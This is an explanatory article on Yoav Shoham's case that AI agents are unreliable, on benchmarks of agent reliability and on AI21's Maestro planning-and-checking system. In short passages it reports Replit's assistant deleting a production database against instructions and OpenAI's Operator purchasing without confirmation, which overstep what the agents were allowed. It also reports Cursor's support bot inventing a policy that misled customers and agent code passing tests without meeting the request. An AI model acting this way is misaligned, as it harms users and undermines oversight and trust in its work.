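# Yoav Shoham on reliable AI agents, and AI21's Maestro system

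## Who is Yoav Shoham, and what does he say is wrong with AI agents?

Yoav Shoham is an Israeli computer scientist, a professor emeritus at Stanford University and a co-founder of AI21 Labs, a Tel Aviv company that sells artificial intelligence to businesses. He studied at the Technion in Haifa, earned his doctorate at Yale, and taught for 28 years at Stanford, where he also directed the AI Lab, as Sharlin (2024) noted in *Beyond experimentation*. Much of his research was on multiagent systems, in which independent decision-makers, whether programs or people, interact, each with its own information and goals. In a 1993 paper, he treated the software agent as a basic unit of programming. He was the founding chair of the AI Index, an annual report on trends in the field, and sold three startups before founding AI21 in 2017 with Amnon Shashua and Ori Goshen.

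Since 2024 Shoham has argued that the AI agents now on sale are too unreliable for work where mistakes are expensive. He thinks the technology is powerful but the marketing greatly overstates what it can do. He wants companies to build a system around the language model to check and control what it does.

### What the terms mean

A large language model (LLM) is a statistical model trained on text. It produces an answer by predicting one piece of text after another, and a likely continuation is not guaranteed to be true.

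An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over several steps and takes actions, such as calling tools, without a person directing each step. Suppose a customer wants her money back for a vacuum cleaner. An LLM on its own can draft a reply, but an agent could look up the order, compare its date with the shop's return period, issue the refund and write to her. The tools here are the order database and the payment service, which are ordinary programs.

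Orchestration means deciding which model, tool or piece of code runs at each step of a task, and in what order. Shoham gave ChatGPT as an example in *Both the utopia and apocalypse scenarios ignore AI's limitations*, an interview with Diana Bahur-Nir published by CTech on 13 April 2026. He pointed out that a whole system behind the chat window picks the model or tool, and can pass a mathematical problem to a calculator. In the same interview, he also used "orchestration" more narrowly, to mean managing several agents working in parallel. He calls a language model combined with tools, data sources, ordinary code and checks an "AI system".

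### From ridiculous answers to "prompt and pray"

In January 2024, Shoham's objections were still mostly about vocabulary. Sharlin, an executive at the software company Amdocs, billed a podcast episode with him as explaining why he doubted that "GenAI" truly exists. Shoham made a more careful statement that June in *Understanding Understanding* (2024), a paper he wrote with the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown. It proposes a test of whether a machine or a person understands a subject, judged only by the answers given. The examiner first fixes the range of questions. To pass, the candidate must get a decent overall grade across that range and avoid ridiculous answers. Some ordinary wrong answers are acceptable, and so is "I don't know".

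An examiner can't ask every question in a sizable subject, so the examiner draws questions at random and uses statistics to bound how often a ridiculous answer would turn up. To be 95% confident that fewer than one answer in a thousand is ridiculous, an examiner must ask about 3,000 random questions and get no ridiculous answers. Explanations reduce the number of questions needed, because someone who can explain one answer can usually answer many similar questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded that, by this test, the LLMs of the time did not understand any nontrivial subject.

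That test makes most of what Shoham has said about agents since then easier to follow. He cares more about nonsense than about ordinary error, and would rather a machine decline to answer than bluff. He was still working on the distinction in 2026, when he told CTech that understanding also requires a compact method. Someone who has only memorised products doesn't understand multiplication, while someone with a procedure that works for any pair of numbers is closer to understanding it.

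By early 2025 Shoham was addressing businesses. In a Fortune essay on 10 February, he called the usual way of working with LLMs "prompt and pray", meaning that the user sends a request and hopes the answer is right. Two days later, in a talk listed as Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI in the Enterprise* (2025), he discussed whether agents were real progress or the latest hype, and the shift he expected from models to complete AI systems.

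Globes' *Yoav Shoham*, an interview headlined "AI isn't too smart, it's too dumb", appeared on 30 March 2025, the week after AI21 launched Maestro, its system for planning and checking the work of AI agents. Shoham said companies test hundreds of AI projects and launch very few, just 6% by a figure he credited to Amazon Web Services. He named inaccuracy as the main reason. The low launch rate shows that companies are struggling with AI, but not how much of the struggle comes from wrong answers, because projects can fail for many reasons. Shoham has since listed several. In a speech in October 2025, reported in CTech's *AI will become another employee*, he quoted an MIT study in which 95% of AI projects failed, and put part of the blame on organisations and on how hard the product manager's job has become. In April 2026 he added cost and the difficulty of seeing how a model reached its conclusion.

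### Agentwashing and the Cursor case

In July 2025 Shoham turned from language models in general to agents, with two essays that make much the same case. The first appeared in MIT Technology Review on 3 July. The second, *OpenAI lit the spark, but real agents require more than hype*, appeared in the Israeli business daily Calcalist on 22 July, just after OpenAI launched its Agent Mode. In it he complained that companies now call almost any tool an agent if it uses AI or strings commands together. With no agreed definition, a seller can present a limited product as a revolutionary one. He used the term "agentwashing" for marketing simple automation as an autonomous agent.

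He wants buyers to be able to tell a simple script from an agent with real autonomy. To do that, they need the seller to explain how independently the product operates, what its limitations are, and what oversight and safeguards it has. For the refund agent above, a buyer would want to know whether it can pay out money without approval and up to what amount, which kinds of request it handles badly, who reviews its decisions, and what stops a mistaken payment from going out. The seller can answer these questions without revealing how the model works.

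Many others had noticed the problem. In March 2025, Lazzaro (2025) described in Fortune a "definitional chaos" in which some companies, including OpenAI, kept changing and contradicting their own definitions. She also made a point that Shoham's essay only implies, that buyers can't compare the benchmark scores of two products called agents if the products do different things. *The dangers of AI "agentwashing"*, by the consultancy Thoughtworks, also uses the word "agentwashing", for labeling everything from simple scripts to chatbots as agents.

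Two months after the Calcalist essay, the software developer Simon Willison, who had long avoided the word "agent", decided that it had become usable. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The model requests an action, a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the goal is met or the program stops. The definition is a good one because it excludes fixed scripts with no model in them and chatbots that only write replies, which addresses a fair amount of Shoham's complaint. Agreement was still incomplete in October 2025, when Willison found OpenAI telling the press that an agent is "a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user", which he thought much vaguer.

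Most of Shoham's questions would remain open even if everyone adopted Willison's definition, because it only identifies a mechanism. A loop fits the definition whether a person approves its every action or it has unsupervised access to a company's bank account, and whether it fails once in ten tasks or once in ten thousand. So Shoham was right to ask for disclosure, but he overstated how much of the trouble comes from the lack of a shared definition.

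Shoham's main example of an agent going wrong is the automated support for Cursor, an AI programming assistant. Users reported that it had told them they couldn't use the software on more than one device. Cursor had no such policy, and the model had made up the restriction. Shoham insists that the error came from the way the model behaves, not from an infrastructure glitch. He argues that when an automated system speaks for an organisation, an invention like this can mislead customers, erode their trust and lead them to cancel subscriptions.

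The case illustrates Shoham's remedy better than it illustrates a problem with agents. A company knows its own policies, so a program could check whether any rule quoted in a reply appears in the company's documents, and hold back the reply if it doesn't. This is the sort of surrounding system he has in mind, one that can also answer "I'm not sure". But as he tells the story, the support software only answered a question, without working through a task in several steps or taking any other action. By Willison's definition, and arguably by Shoham's own standard of "real autonomy", it may not have been an agent. It was an LLM whose replies people took as official. One anecdote also doesn't show how often this happens.

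### What an error costs

Shoham judges a system by the consequences of its mistakes, and he often uses a 5% error rate as his example. He told Globes in March 2025 that in business, if you are brilliant 95% of the time and talk nonsense the other 5%, "you're dead". In his October 2025 speech, he said that a student can get away with being wrong 5% of the time but that this would be catastrophic for a doctor, and that the problem is even more serious in processes with many steps. In April 2026, he told CTech that enterprise customers will not trust a supplier who is wrong 5% of the time.

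In that last interview, Shoham, an amateur sculptor, described asking Gemini and ChatGPT about a stone that he wasn't sure was natural. They gave plausible arguments based on its shape and hairline markings, and even supplied the stone's supposed name. He used the episode to show how convincing a false answer can be. Whether the stone is chalk or flint hardly matters to a sculptor, he said, but a surgeon who decides to operate based on wrong information does far greater harm, and an investor who relies on a faulty summary of a financial report may lose a lot of money.

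A little arithmetic makes Shoham's point more exact. Let *v* be what a business gains from a right answer, *c* what it loses from a wrong one, and *p* the share of answers that are wrong. The business breaks even when (1 − *p*)*v* = *pc*. At an error rate of 5%, the system is worth having if a wrong answer costs less than 19 times what a right answer earns, and loses money if it costs more. The French retailer Fnac, an AI21 customer, seems to have reasoned roughly this way. Shoham told CTech that Fnac first used AI21's technology to write product descriptions, and extended it to customers' problems with their purchases only after gaining confidence in it.

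Shoham stresses that readers who don't already know the subject will miss errors in long, fluent answers. If an expert has to read every answer to catch the bad ones, even the correct answers are less valuable, because they take expert time to check.

The 5% figure is an illustration. Shoham cited no measurement for it, and he gave the same figure in March 2025, October 2025 and April 2026, though the models changed a great deal over that period. He also doesn't compare it with the error rate of the people who do the work now, such as doctors and bank clerks, and a buyer choosing between a person and a machine needs both numbers. His partial answer, which goes back to the 2024 paper, is that the machine makes different kinds of mistakes. A tired clerk misreads a date, whereas an LLM may cite a rule that never existed, and the people around it aren't in the habit of watching for that.

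He also doesn't apply the standard everywhere. He thinks language models are reasonable to use where nobody can know the answer and a statistical forecast is the best anyone can do, as with the weather. He objects to relying on them in fields where a correct answer exists and they have a real chance of missing it. Medicine is hard to classify this way, because a diagnosis is often a forecast too. In such cases, the harm an error would do is a better guide than whether a right answer exists.

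### Larger risks, and what he sells

Shoham's view of catastrophic risk follows from the same diagnosis. He told CTech that people who expect AI to remake the economy and people who expect it to destroy humanity both believe its potential is unlimited and ignore its limits. When Globes asked him about Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who left Google to warn about the dangers of AI, he said he respected Hinton but disagreed with him. He considers it a very open question whether machines can compete with human intelligence, and he thinks "death notices for the human race" are a stretch. He worries more about the loss of reliable public information, on which he thinks liberal democracy depends. AI's ability to imitate people's faces and voices keeps him up at night.

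This is a reasonable comment on the products of 2025 and 2026, but it doesn't fully answer Hinton. Present limits count against a future catastrophe only if they last, and Shoham doesn't claim that they will. He told CTech that the hype may turn out to be insufficient over the next decade, and he expects researchers eventually to combine statistical models with explicit symbolic reasoning. He is also trying to remove the limits himself through orchestration and checking. If these make AI systems dependable, unreliability will no longer be a reason to doubt what the systems could do. He also compares today's systems to a brilliant employee who can destroy the company with a wave of his hand, which suggests that an unreliable system can be dangerous without being especially clever.

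Shoham also sells the kind of system he is calling for. His July essay in Calcalist presents Maestro as an example, and his company has since come to depend on it more. CTech's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers* reported in May 2026 that AI21 was dismissing 110 of its 180 employees and ending work on Jamba, its family of language models, which left Maestro as effectively its only active product. Shashua left in July, according to the headlines on CTech's *AI21 Labs* page. In November, Gilad (2026) interviewed the two remaining founders in *עברנו חמישה שלבי אבל בשעה* about their mistakes and about a new product that Nvidia had embraced.

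This is a reason to be careful with what Shoham says about particular products, but it doesn't make his diagnosis wrong, and he had set out the core of it in an academic paper before Maestro existed. In the March 2025 interview, Globes asked him whether Jamba, which AI21 was then still selling, ever made mistakes. He answered, "We're talking about almost zero errors." A few questions later, he said that models will always have some degree of inaccuracy.

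## Why does he think a language model alone cannot make a reliable agent, and is he right?

In his Fortune essay of 10 February, *AI ‘prompt and pray’ hasn’t cut it in the enterprise*, Shoham (2025) started from how an LLM produces an answer. The model learns a probability distribution over possible outputs during training and draws each answer from it. Many answers are excellent and some are absurd, and the user doesn't know beforehand which kind is coming, which Shoham compared to a box of chocolates. He wrote that LLMs can do arithmetic but will never be as reliable at it as a Hewlett-Packard calculator from the 1970s.

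That premise alone is weak support for his conclusion. A distribution can put almost all its weight on the right answer, and he and Leyton-Brown had conceded in *Understanding Understanding* that most LLMs do well at naming capital cities. Removing the randomness wouldn't guarantee correct answers, because a program that always takes the model's most probable answer will get the same reply every time, and that reply can still be wrong. A buyer needs to know how often the model errs on the buyer's own work, which only measurement can establish.

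Shoham listed four shortcomings of LLMs. They lack access to recent or private data, their reasoning is faulty, they cost a lot to run, and users have little control over any of this. He considered the first essentially solved, because companies already used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant documents and passes them to the model along with the question. Reasoning was a harder problem, which he illustrated with a financial analyst who wants to project a company's future from regulatory filings, industry reports and press coverage. A calculator can handle the arithmetic, but mapping the possible scenarios and judging how likely each is requires more general reasoning and planning.

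Hardly anyone disputes that an LLM needs other software around it. Shoham wrote that companies never use LLMs as standalone products, and an agent by Willison's definition already has tools and a program that runs them. The disagreement is over whether the model should plan and check its own work or a separate program should do this by rules the model doesn't set. Reasoning models are the main attempt to have the model plan and check its own work, so Shoham's argument depends a lot on his case against them.

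### The case against reasoning models

A reasoning model is an LLM further trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. In Shoham's account, OpenAI's o1 was the first to do this robustly, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, drew the most attention. He granted that the chains often work in subjects such as mathematics, where there are clear ways to verify an answer. Elsewhere he thought users were still praying that the answer was right, and he suggested calling these systems "large musing models". He gave three reasons briefly, saying that the technical detail deserved a separate discussion.

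One reason he gives is that language models search poorly. A problem with ten steps and five plausible continuations at each step has almost ten million possible chains, and a model that writes out a handful of them may never come near a good one. He also said that the models can't separate sound reasoning from statistically likely text. The same process produces valid inferences and ones that only sound valid. The last reason is that they don't adjust how much time and money they use to suit the problem. He mentioned reports of o1 "thinking" for 30 minutes, at a cost of several dollars, and argued that no company could afford this at scale without control and oversight.

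The objection about search looks weaker now than when he made it, at least for mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, along with formal versions of many of the proofs, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A model can't produce new theorems by musing, and a search can find a proof even if it is far from optimal.

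His point about soundness has held up better. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. A wrong sign in a fluent proof is an example of likely but unsound text. Formal proofs remedy such errors because an ordinary program can check them line by line. The model still can't reliably tell good reasoning from bad, but this matters much less where a checker exists. Pairing a model with a checker is close to what Shoham recommends. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found the recent speed-up in AI progress concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can easily verify an answer. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs, works best in those subjects.

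How much it makes sense to spend on agents depends on what the work is worth. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI valued its median researcher's use of agents in October 2026 at $2,400 a day at list prices. That may be worth paying for an AI lab, but not for a shop answering questions about vacuum cleaners.

### How errors compound

In his October 2025 speech, Shoham said that errors are a more serious problem in processes with many steps. The usual argument is that if a task has *n* steps, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

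| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that gets 95% of steps right will therefore fail most tasks that take 20 steps. To finish 95% of those tasks, it could make only about one error in every 390 steps.

The formula assumes that every step must succeed and that no step affects another, but neither assumption holds in real work. An agent can recover from a failed step, for example by running the code it wrote, reading the error message and fixing the fault. If it repairs four out of five of its own errors, its 95% success rate per step effectively becomes 99%, and it finishes 82% of 20-step tasks instead of 36%. Dependence between steps can also cause failures. If the refund agent misreads the return policy at the start, it may carry out every later step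 perfectly and still pay the wrong customer, with no error message to alert it.

Early evidence supported the general idea. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills and knowledge needed for single steps.

### How many questions it takes to find out

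An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps looks much the same in a demonstration as one that succeeds at 99.9%, but over 100 steps the first usually fails and the second rarely does. Telling them apart takes a lot of testing, and Leyton-Brown and Shoham's exam can be used to calculate how much.

Each question in the exam has a probability, so that common or important questions can count for more. The examiner scores every answer from 0 to 1, and the passing average might be 0.7. A ridiculous answer is one that scores 0. The score for "I don't know" depends on the question, and is close to 0 for 1 + 1 but high for a famous open problem.

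The figure of about 3,000 questions comes from the limit on ridiculous answers. If one answer in a thousand were ridiculous, the probability that an examiner would see none in *n* random questions is 0.999ⁿ. This drops below 5% at *n* = 2,995, which gives the 95% confidence. Failing a bad candidate takes fewer questions. Ten ridiculous answers in 1,000 questions are enough, though one in 100 is not.

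The exam is expensive if people have to mark it. Leyton-Brown and Shoham reckoned that 10,000 questions at $10 each would cost six figures, and the examiner would have to start again whenever the developer retrained the model. Explanations make the exam cheaper. If half the questions are about multiplication and half about literature, and the machine shows the procedure it uses to multiply, the examiner can ask only about literature. Each of those questions then counts double towards the limit on nonsense. This works only if the machine always uses the procedure it describes, which Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledged was an optimistic assumption.

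Their verdict that LLMs did not understand any nontrivial subject was about the models of June 2024, and it tells us little about the models of late 2026. They supported it with an example that they said was not a rare case. The method is still useful, and it is sobering for anyone selling agents. The exam tests single answers, so a machine that barely passed, with one ridiculous answer in a thousand, would have only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand steps without a ridiculous answer.

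### The length of task an agent can finish

METR's main measure is the time horizon. METR gives agents software tasks, finds out how long each one takes a human expert, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those success rates. METR's figures for GPT-5, released in August 2025, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and only 25 minutes at 80%, as relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

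Progress since then has been fast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave METR's 50% estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had so few long tasks. METR added much longer tasks in its November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. The growth trend is more certain than the lengths. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time barely changed, while uncertainty about how long the tasks take people could shift the lengths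 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

These numbers also allow a rough test of the compounding formula. If an agent ran the same small risk of a fatal error in every minute of human work, a 50% horizon of 137 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. METR's figure for GPT-5 was 25 minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports another result the formula doesn't predict. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, and difficulty rose steadily only beyond 30 minutes.

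The likely reason is that tasks differ in kind as well as in length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run were a coin flip, all six would agree on only about 3% of tasks. Errors do accumulate over long tasks, but an agent also has particular things it can't do, and running it again won't help with those. Shoham's box of chocolates describes this poorly. A company that could identify the safe third beforehand could give an agent those tasks with some confidence.

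It is hard to tell at present whether he is right. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and measured reliability separately from accuracy, the share of tasks solved. They asked whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, whether it copes with a rephrased request or a broken tool, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much harm it does when it breaks a rule. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share *p* of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability rose only a little. Rabanser and colleagues identified consistency and predictability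 as most in need of work.

This is the best independent support for Shoham's position, because it suggests that waiting for a more capable model is not a dependable way to get reliability. But the overall score is stricter than most customers need. It drops when an agent reaches the right answer by a different route or at a different cost each time, which matters to an auditor but not to someone who just wants a bug fixed. The tests also predate the models released in autumn 2026.

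### Tests and real work

METR's tasks are unusually tidy. They come with complete instructions, and in most of its research METR has used tasks that a program can score. When METR's staff instead judged the agents' work as a whole, the agents did substantially worse.

Records from inside AI companies show a similar gap. The Rundown AI reported that between March and October 2026, the share of tasks OpenAI's agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the gain may have come from researchers learning what to delegate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in the same data, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. In September, in *Research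 acceleration* (2026), OpenAI had announced an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both accounts can be accurate, because an agent can sometimes finish a three-day task and still fail at most four-hour ones.

At 80% success, the horizons are much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Naam (2026) estimated them from company data, and Faisal put these estimates at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam's comparison may be too severe, because real work includes requests that nobody could fulfil. If more than a fifth of the requests at every length were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any length. But the results were also discouraging in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra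 at real work?*, where Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

Agents are weakest at tasks for which nobody can write a test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers to use, and the researchers found none of them useful. Faisal says Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on this task, though, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it.

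Automatic tests probably explain a good deal of what agents have achieved in long software tasks. During training, tests provide the reward. While an agent is working, a failed test shows that a step has gone wrong, so the agent can repair it before the error spreads. This fits Shoham's view that reliability needs a check from outside the model, but it fits less well with his view that an orchestrator should be in charge. In METR's experiments, the model does the planning, while the program around it mostly supplies tools and runs the loop, and models have managed longer and longer tasks that way. For software, a model with a good set of tests may be most of the system that a company needs. Shoham's financial analyst has no such tests, since nobody can check a projection until the period it covers has passed.

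### When the answer is right and the agent is wrong

Some of the worst failures are unauthorized actions rather than wrong answers. Rabanser and colleagues noted that an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A program that checked only the final answer could miss both failures, since Operator, for example, may well have bought the right item.

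Rabanser and colleagues count rule violations separately and leave them out of the overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look fine on average. METR (2026) found a milder form of the problem in Claude Mythos 5. The model solved software tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and code can pass every test without being what the user asked for.

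In his Fortune essay, Shoham called for "checks and balances" but didn't discuss what an agent is allowed to do. His complaint there about a lack of user control was about data, reasoning and cost. By July 2025 he was asking sellers to disclose their safeguards. For an agent that takes actions, the check has to come before the action. If the database refuses delete commands from the agent's account, it doesn't matter how the model interprets its instructions. This may be the best argument for building a system around the model, and it still applies to better models because more capable agents can do more damage.

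### His forecast for 2025

Shoham ended the essay by predicting that the technology would be mature enough by the end of 2025 for AI systems to play a major role in large companies. He expected these companies to gain the confidence to move from mass experimentation to mass deployment. His baseline was the Amazon Web Services figure of 6% of projects in production.

He never said what share would count as mass deployment, but by his own account it didn't happen in 2025. That October he quoted an MIT study in which 95% of AI projects failed. Failing isn't the same as never reaching production, so the two figures don't show that nothing had changed. But both are far from mass deployment, and in April 2026 he was still explaining why enterprise customers hold back.

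Some workplaces have since started using agents heavily. In October 2026, OpenAI's researchers each ran agents for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, eleven times as much as before. But they work at the company that builds the agents and are unusually well placed to catch mistakes. Assessing ordinary companies in 2026 would require a new count of projects in production, using the same method that produced the 6% figure.

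He was closer to right about the technology, which did improve enormously. He expected the gains to come from systems built around the models, but in coding and mathematics much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning on the models themselves. The reasoning models he had dismissed as musing were built with this approach.

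## How does Maestro plan, check and control a task, and does it work?

AI21 was building systems around language models almost three years before it launched Maestro. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) described an architecture that combines several neural models with separate modules for knowledge and reasoning. Its 17 authors, including Shoham and Leyton-Brown, argued that language models have inherent limits that a systems approach could avoid. The system routes each request to the component that suits it, so a calculator can do the arithmetic while a language model writes the text. AI21 called its own version Jurassic-X.

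Routing addresses Shoham's complaint about arithmetic, but the answer can still be wrong if the language model takes the wrong numbers from a customer's question. Maestro, which AI21 launched on 10 March 2025, keeps the mix of models and tools, but adds a plan for the whole task and checks on the results.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a shop wants a description of a cordless vacuum cleaner. Most people would put the product details, the request and all the conditions into one prompt. A Maestro user lists the conditions separately. That makes them easier to validate, as Belfer (2025), in *Real AI Agents Need Planning, Not Just Prompting*, explained on AI21's behalf. Here the product sheet is the context, writing the description is the task, and the requirements might be:

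- The text has 80 to 120 words.
- The tone is friendly, without slang.
- The text doesn't claim that the cleaner helps people with allergies.

A planner then works out the steps. A short description needs little planning, but a research question may need dozens of steps, some of which depend on others. An execution engine analyses these dependencies and runs independent steps at the same time. It also estimates the cost, delay and probability of success of each possible route, and the planner uses these estimates to choose between routes. If the plan is going badly, the planner can replace it partway through.

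The engine samples several drafts, either from different models or from one model at a high "temperature", a setting that makes the output more varied. It might get three drafts, for example. One is fine but runs to 150 words. Another is the right length but includes a promise to remove 99% of allergens. The third meets both rules but reads like a legal notice. The engine scores them, drops the least promising and tries to repair the rest, perhaps by having a model shorten the long one, and then scores the new versions.

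AI21 Labs' *Walkthrough Guide* explains that this loop scores the output from 0 to 1 on each requirement and sends anything below 1 back for repair. The loop ends when the output meets every requirement or the budget runs out. Users choose a low, medium or high budget of roughly 20, 60 or 100 seconds. AI21 Labs' *Quick Start* adds that a high budget allows multiple repair attempts and parallel processing.

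To its credit, AI21 published a sample run that fails. Maestro is writing a smartphone review, and its budget runs out while the rating still reads "4 out of 5" instead of using star symbols. Two requirements score 1 and the rating scores 0.6. The overall score is 0.67, which matches the share of requirements met in full (the average would be 0.87). Maestro returns the review anyway, with the scores and a reason for the failure. The shop's own software therefore has to decide whether to publish a description that scored 0.67. That falls short of the "guaranteed quality" AI21 advertised at launch, but reporting the failure is useful and close to the "I don't know" that Shoham wants machines to be able to give.

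Maestro also checks only the requirements the user thought to write down. If the description lists the vacuum cleaner's battery life as 90 minutes but the product sheet lists 60, the description still meets all three requirements. To catch this error, the shop would need a fourth requirement that every figure match the sheet.

### Fixed workflows and step-by-step agents

AI21 Labs' *AI21 Introduces Maestro, the World’s First AI Planning and Orchestration System* (2025) contrasted the product with "prompt and pray" and with hard-coded chains, which it called rigid, labour-intensive and prone to failure when conditions change. A programmer could write such a chain for the vacuum cleaner that requests a draft, counts the words, searches for "allerg", and asks again if either check fails. SiliconANGLE's *AI21 debuts Maestro AI planning and orchestration system* (2025) reported that such workflows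 can greatly reduce hallucinations but are difficult to create and maintain.

The hand-coded chain is probably the better choice for ten thousand product descriptions with the same few requirements, because it is cheap and anyone can see what it will do. Maestro is more useful when the steps and requirements change from one request to the next.

The other common design is ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, in which the model reasons about the situation, takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. Belfer objected that it picks only the next step, without planning the whole task. For example, a ReAct agent projecting a company's future might read five long filings one after another, whereas an agent that planned first could read them all at once. But planning ahead helps only as far as the task is predictable. Someone fixing a bug often can't know the second step before seeing the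 error message from the first, which is presumably why Maestro can replan.

Planning isn't unique to Maestro either. Belfer mentioned planners from Microsoft and Hugging Face, and advised the audience to start simple, use ReAct if it works, and turn to a planner and execution engine only when the task is complex enough to need them.

Dagan, in *Elevating long-horizon agentic tasks with orchestrated Test-Time Compute*, presented Maestro as separating decision-making from the language model. This is its more distinctive feature, and the arrangement Shoham argued for. The clearest benefit is control over spending, because ordinary code can enforce a budget regardless of what the model writes. The benefit for accuracy is less certain, since the engine still has to judge which drafts are good and often needs an LLM to do so.

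### What a checker is worth

Suppose a step comes out right with probability *p*, and a checker catches a share *d* of wrong outputs and never rejects a right one. Whenever it rejects an output, the system tries again from scratch. On each attempt, a right output gets through with probability *p* and a wrong one with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). The system keeps trying until something gets through, so the step's final success rate is

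*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)).

With *p* at 95%, a checker on every step can make a large difference to a 20-step task, depending on how good it is.

| Share of errors caught (*d*) | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 95% | 36% |
| 25% | 96.2% | 46% |
| 50% | 97.4% | 59% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 90% |
| 99% | 99.95% | 99% |

With *d* at 90%, the system averages about 1.05 attempts per step, so retries add little work beyond the checking itself. This is the best quantitative case for Maestro's design, though it shifts the reliability problem from the model to the checker.

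For some requirements *d* can be close to 1. Ordinary code counts words without error and can tell whether a file has the right format. The banned allergy claim is harder to detect. A search for "allerg" catches the draft above but misses "enjoy spring without sneezing". To catch that, or to check tone, the system needs something that understands the sentence, which in practice means another LLM.

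LLM judges can be poor at catching errors. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, Ahmed, Sahai and Leong had 14 LLMs assess feedback that the same models had written on 366 faulty high-school Python programs. The judges recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. A checker like that would raise the success rate over 20 steps from 36% to 46% at most. Judging feedback on code is harder than judging whether a product description is friendly, so Maestro's judges may well do better on many requirements, but AI21's guides give no error rate for them.

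AI21 found a fault in one of its own judges, according to Plushcap's *April 2026 Summaries* (2026), a digest of the company's blog. The judge was an LLM inside Maestro that evaluated solutions to problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software issues. It rated minimal, clean code that looked like a model answer above less polished code that actually worked. The researchers first suspected that the LLM had been trained on the benchmark, but the bias persisted on a newer dataset free of that problem. They reduced the bias by writing more detailed instructions that put correctness before style. They could tell that the judge was wrong because software can be run and tested, but a company that asks an LLM to judge tone has no equivalent check.

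Even tests are imperfect checks. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), researchers paid maintainers of three open-source projects to review AI-written fixes for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that had passed the tests, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The fixes came from older models, up to GPT-5, so the share may be different now.

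The formula also assumes that retries are independent, which is often untrue. GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks on every run. If a model can't do a task at all, and its checker catches 90% of wrong answers and makes independent mistakes, there is a 65% chance that a wrong answer will get through within ten attempts. Allowing more attempts raises that chance. Repair based on specific criticism can do better than a blind retry because the model has information about what was wrong, but at some point the system has to stop and report failure.

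### What AI21 has measured

At launch, AI21 claimed that on difficult tasks with several requirements, Maestro made two models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4o, up to 50% more accurate, and brought the reasoning model o3-mini above 95%. SiliconANGLE described the tests as internal. The 50% figure is the best case, and the announcement doesn't specify whether it means percentage points or a relative gain.

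The result on IFEval, a public benchmark of instructions that a program can verify, such as writing without commas, is more informative. GPT-4o's score rose from about 85% to 91.9% with Maestro, as relayed in Learn Prompting's *AI21 Labs Introduced Maestro*. This is a good result because it removes nearly half of the errors, though accuracy rose by only about 8% in relative terms.

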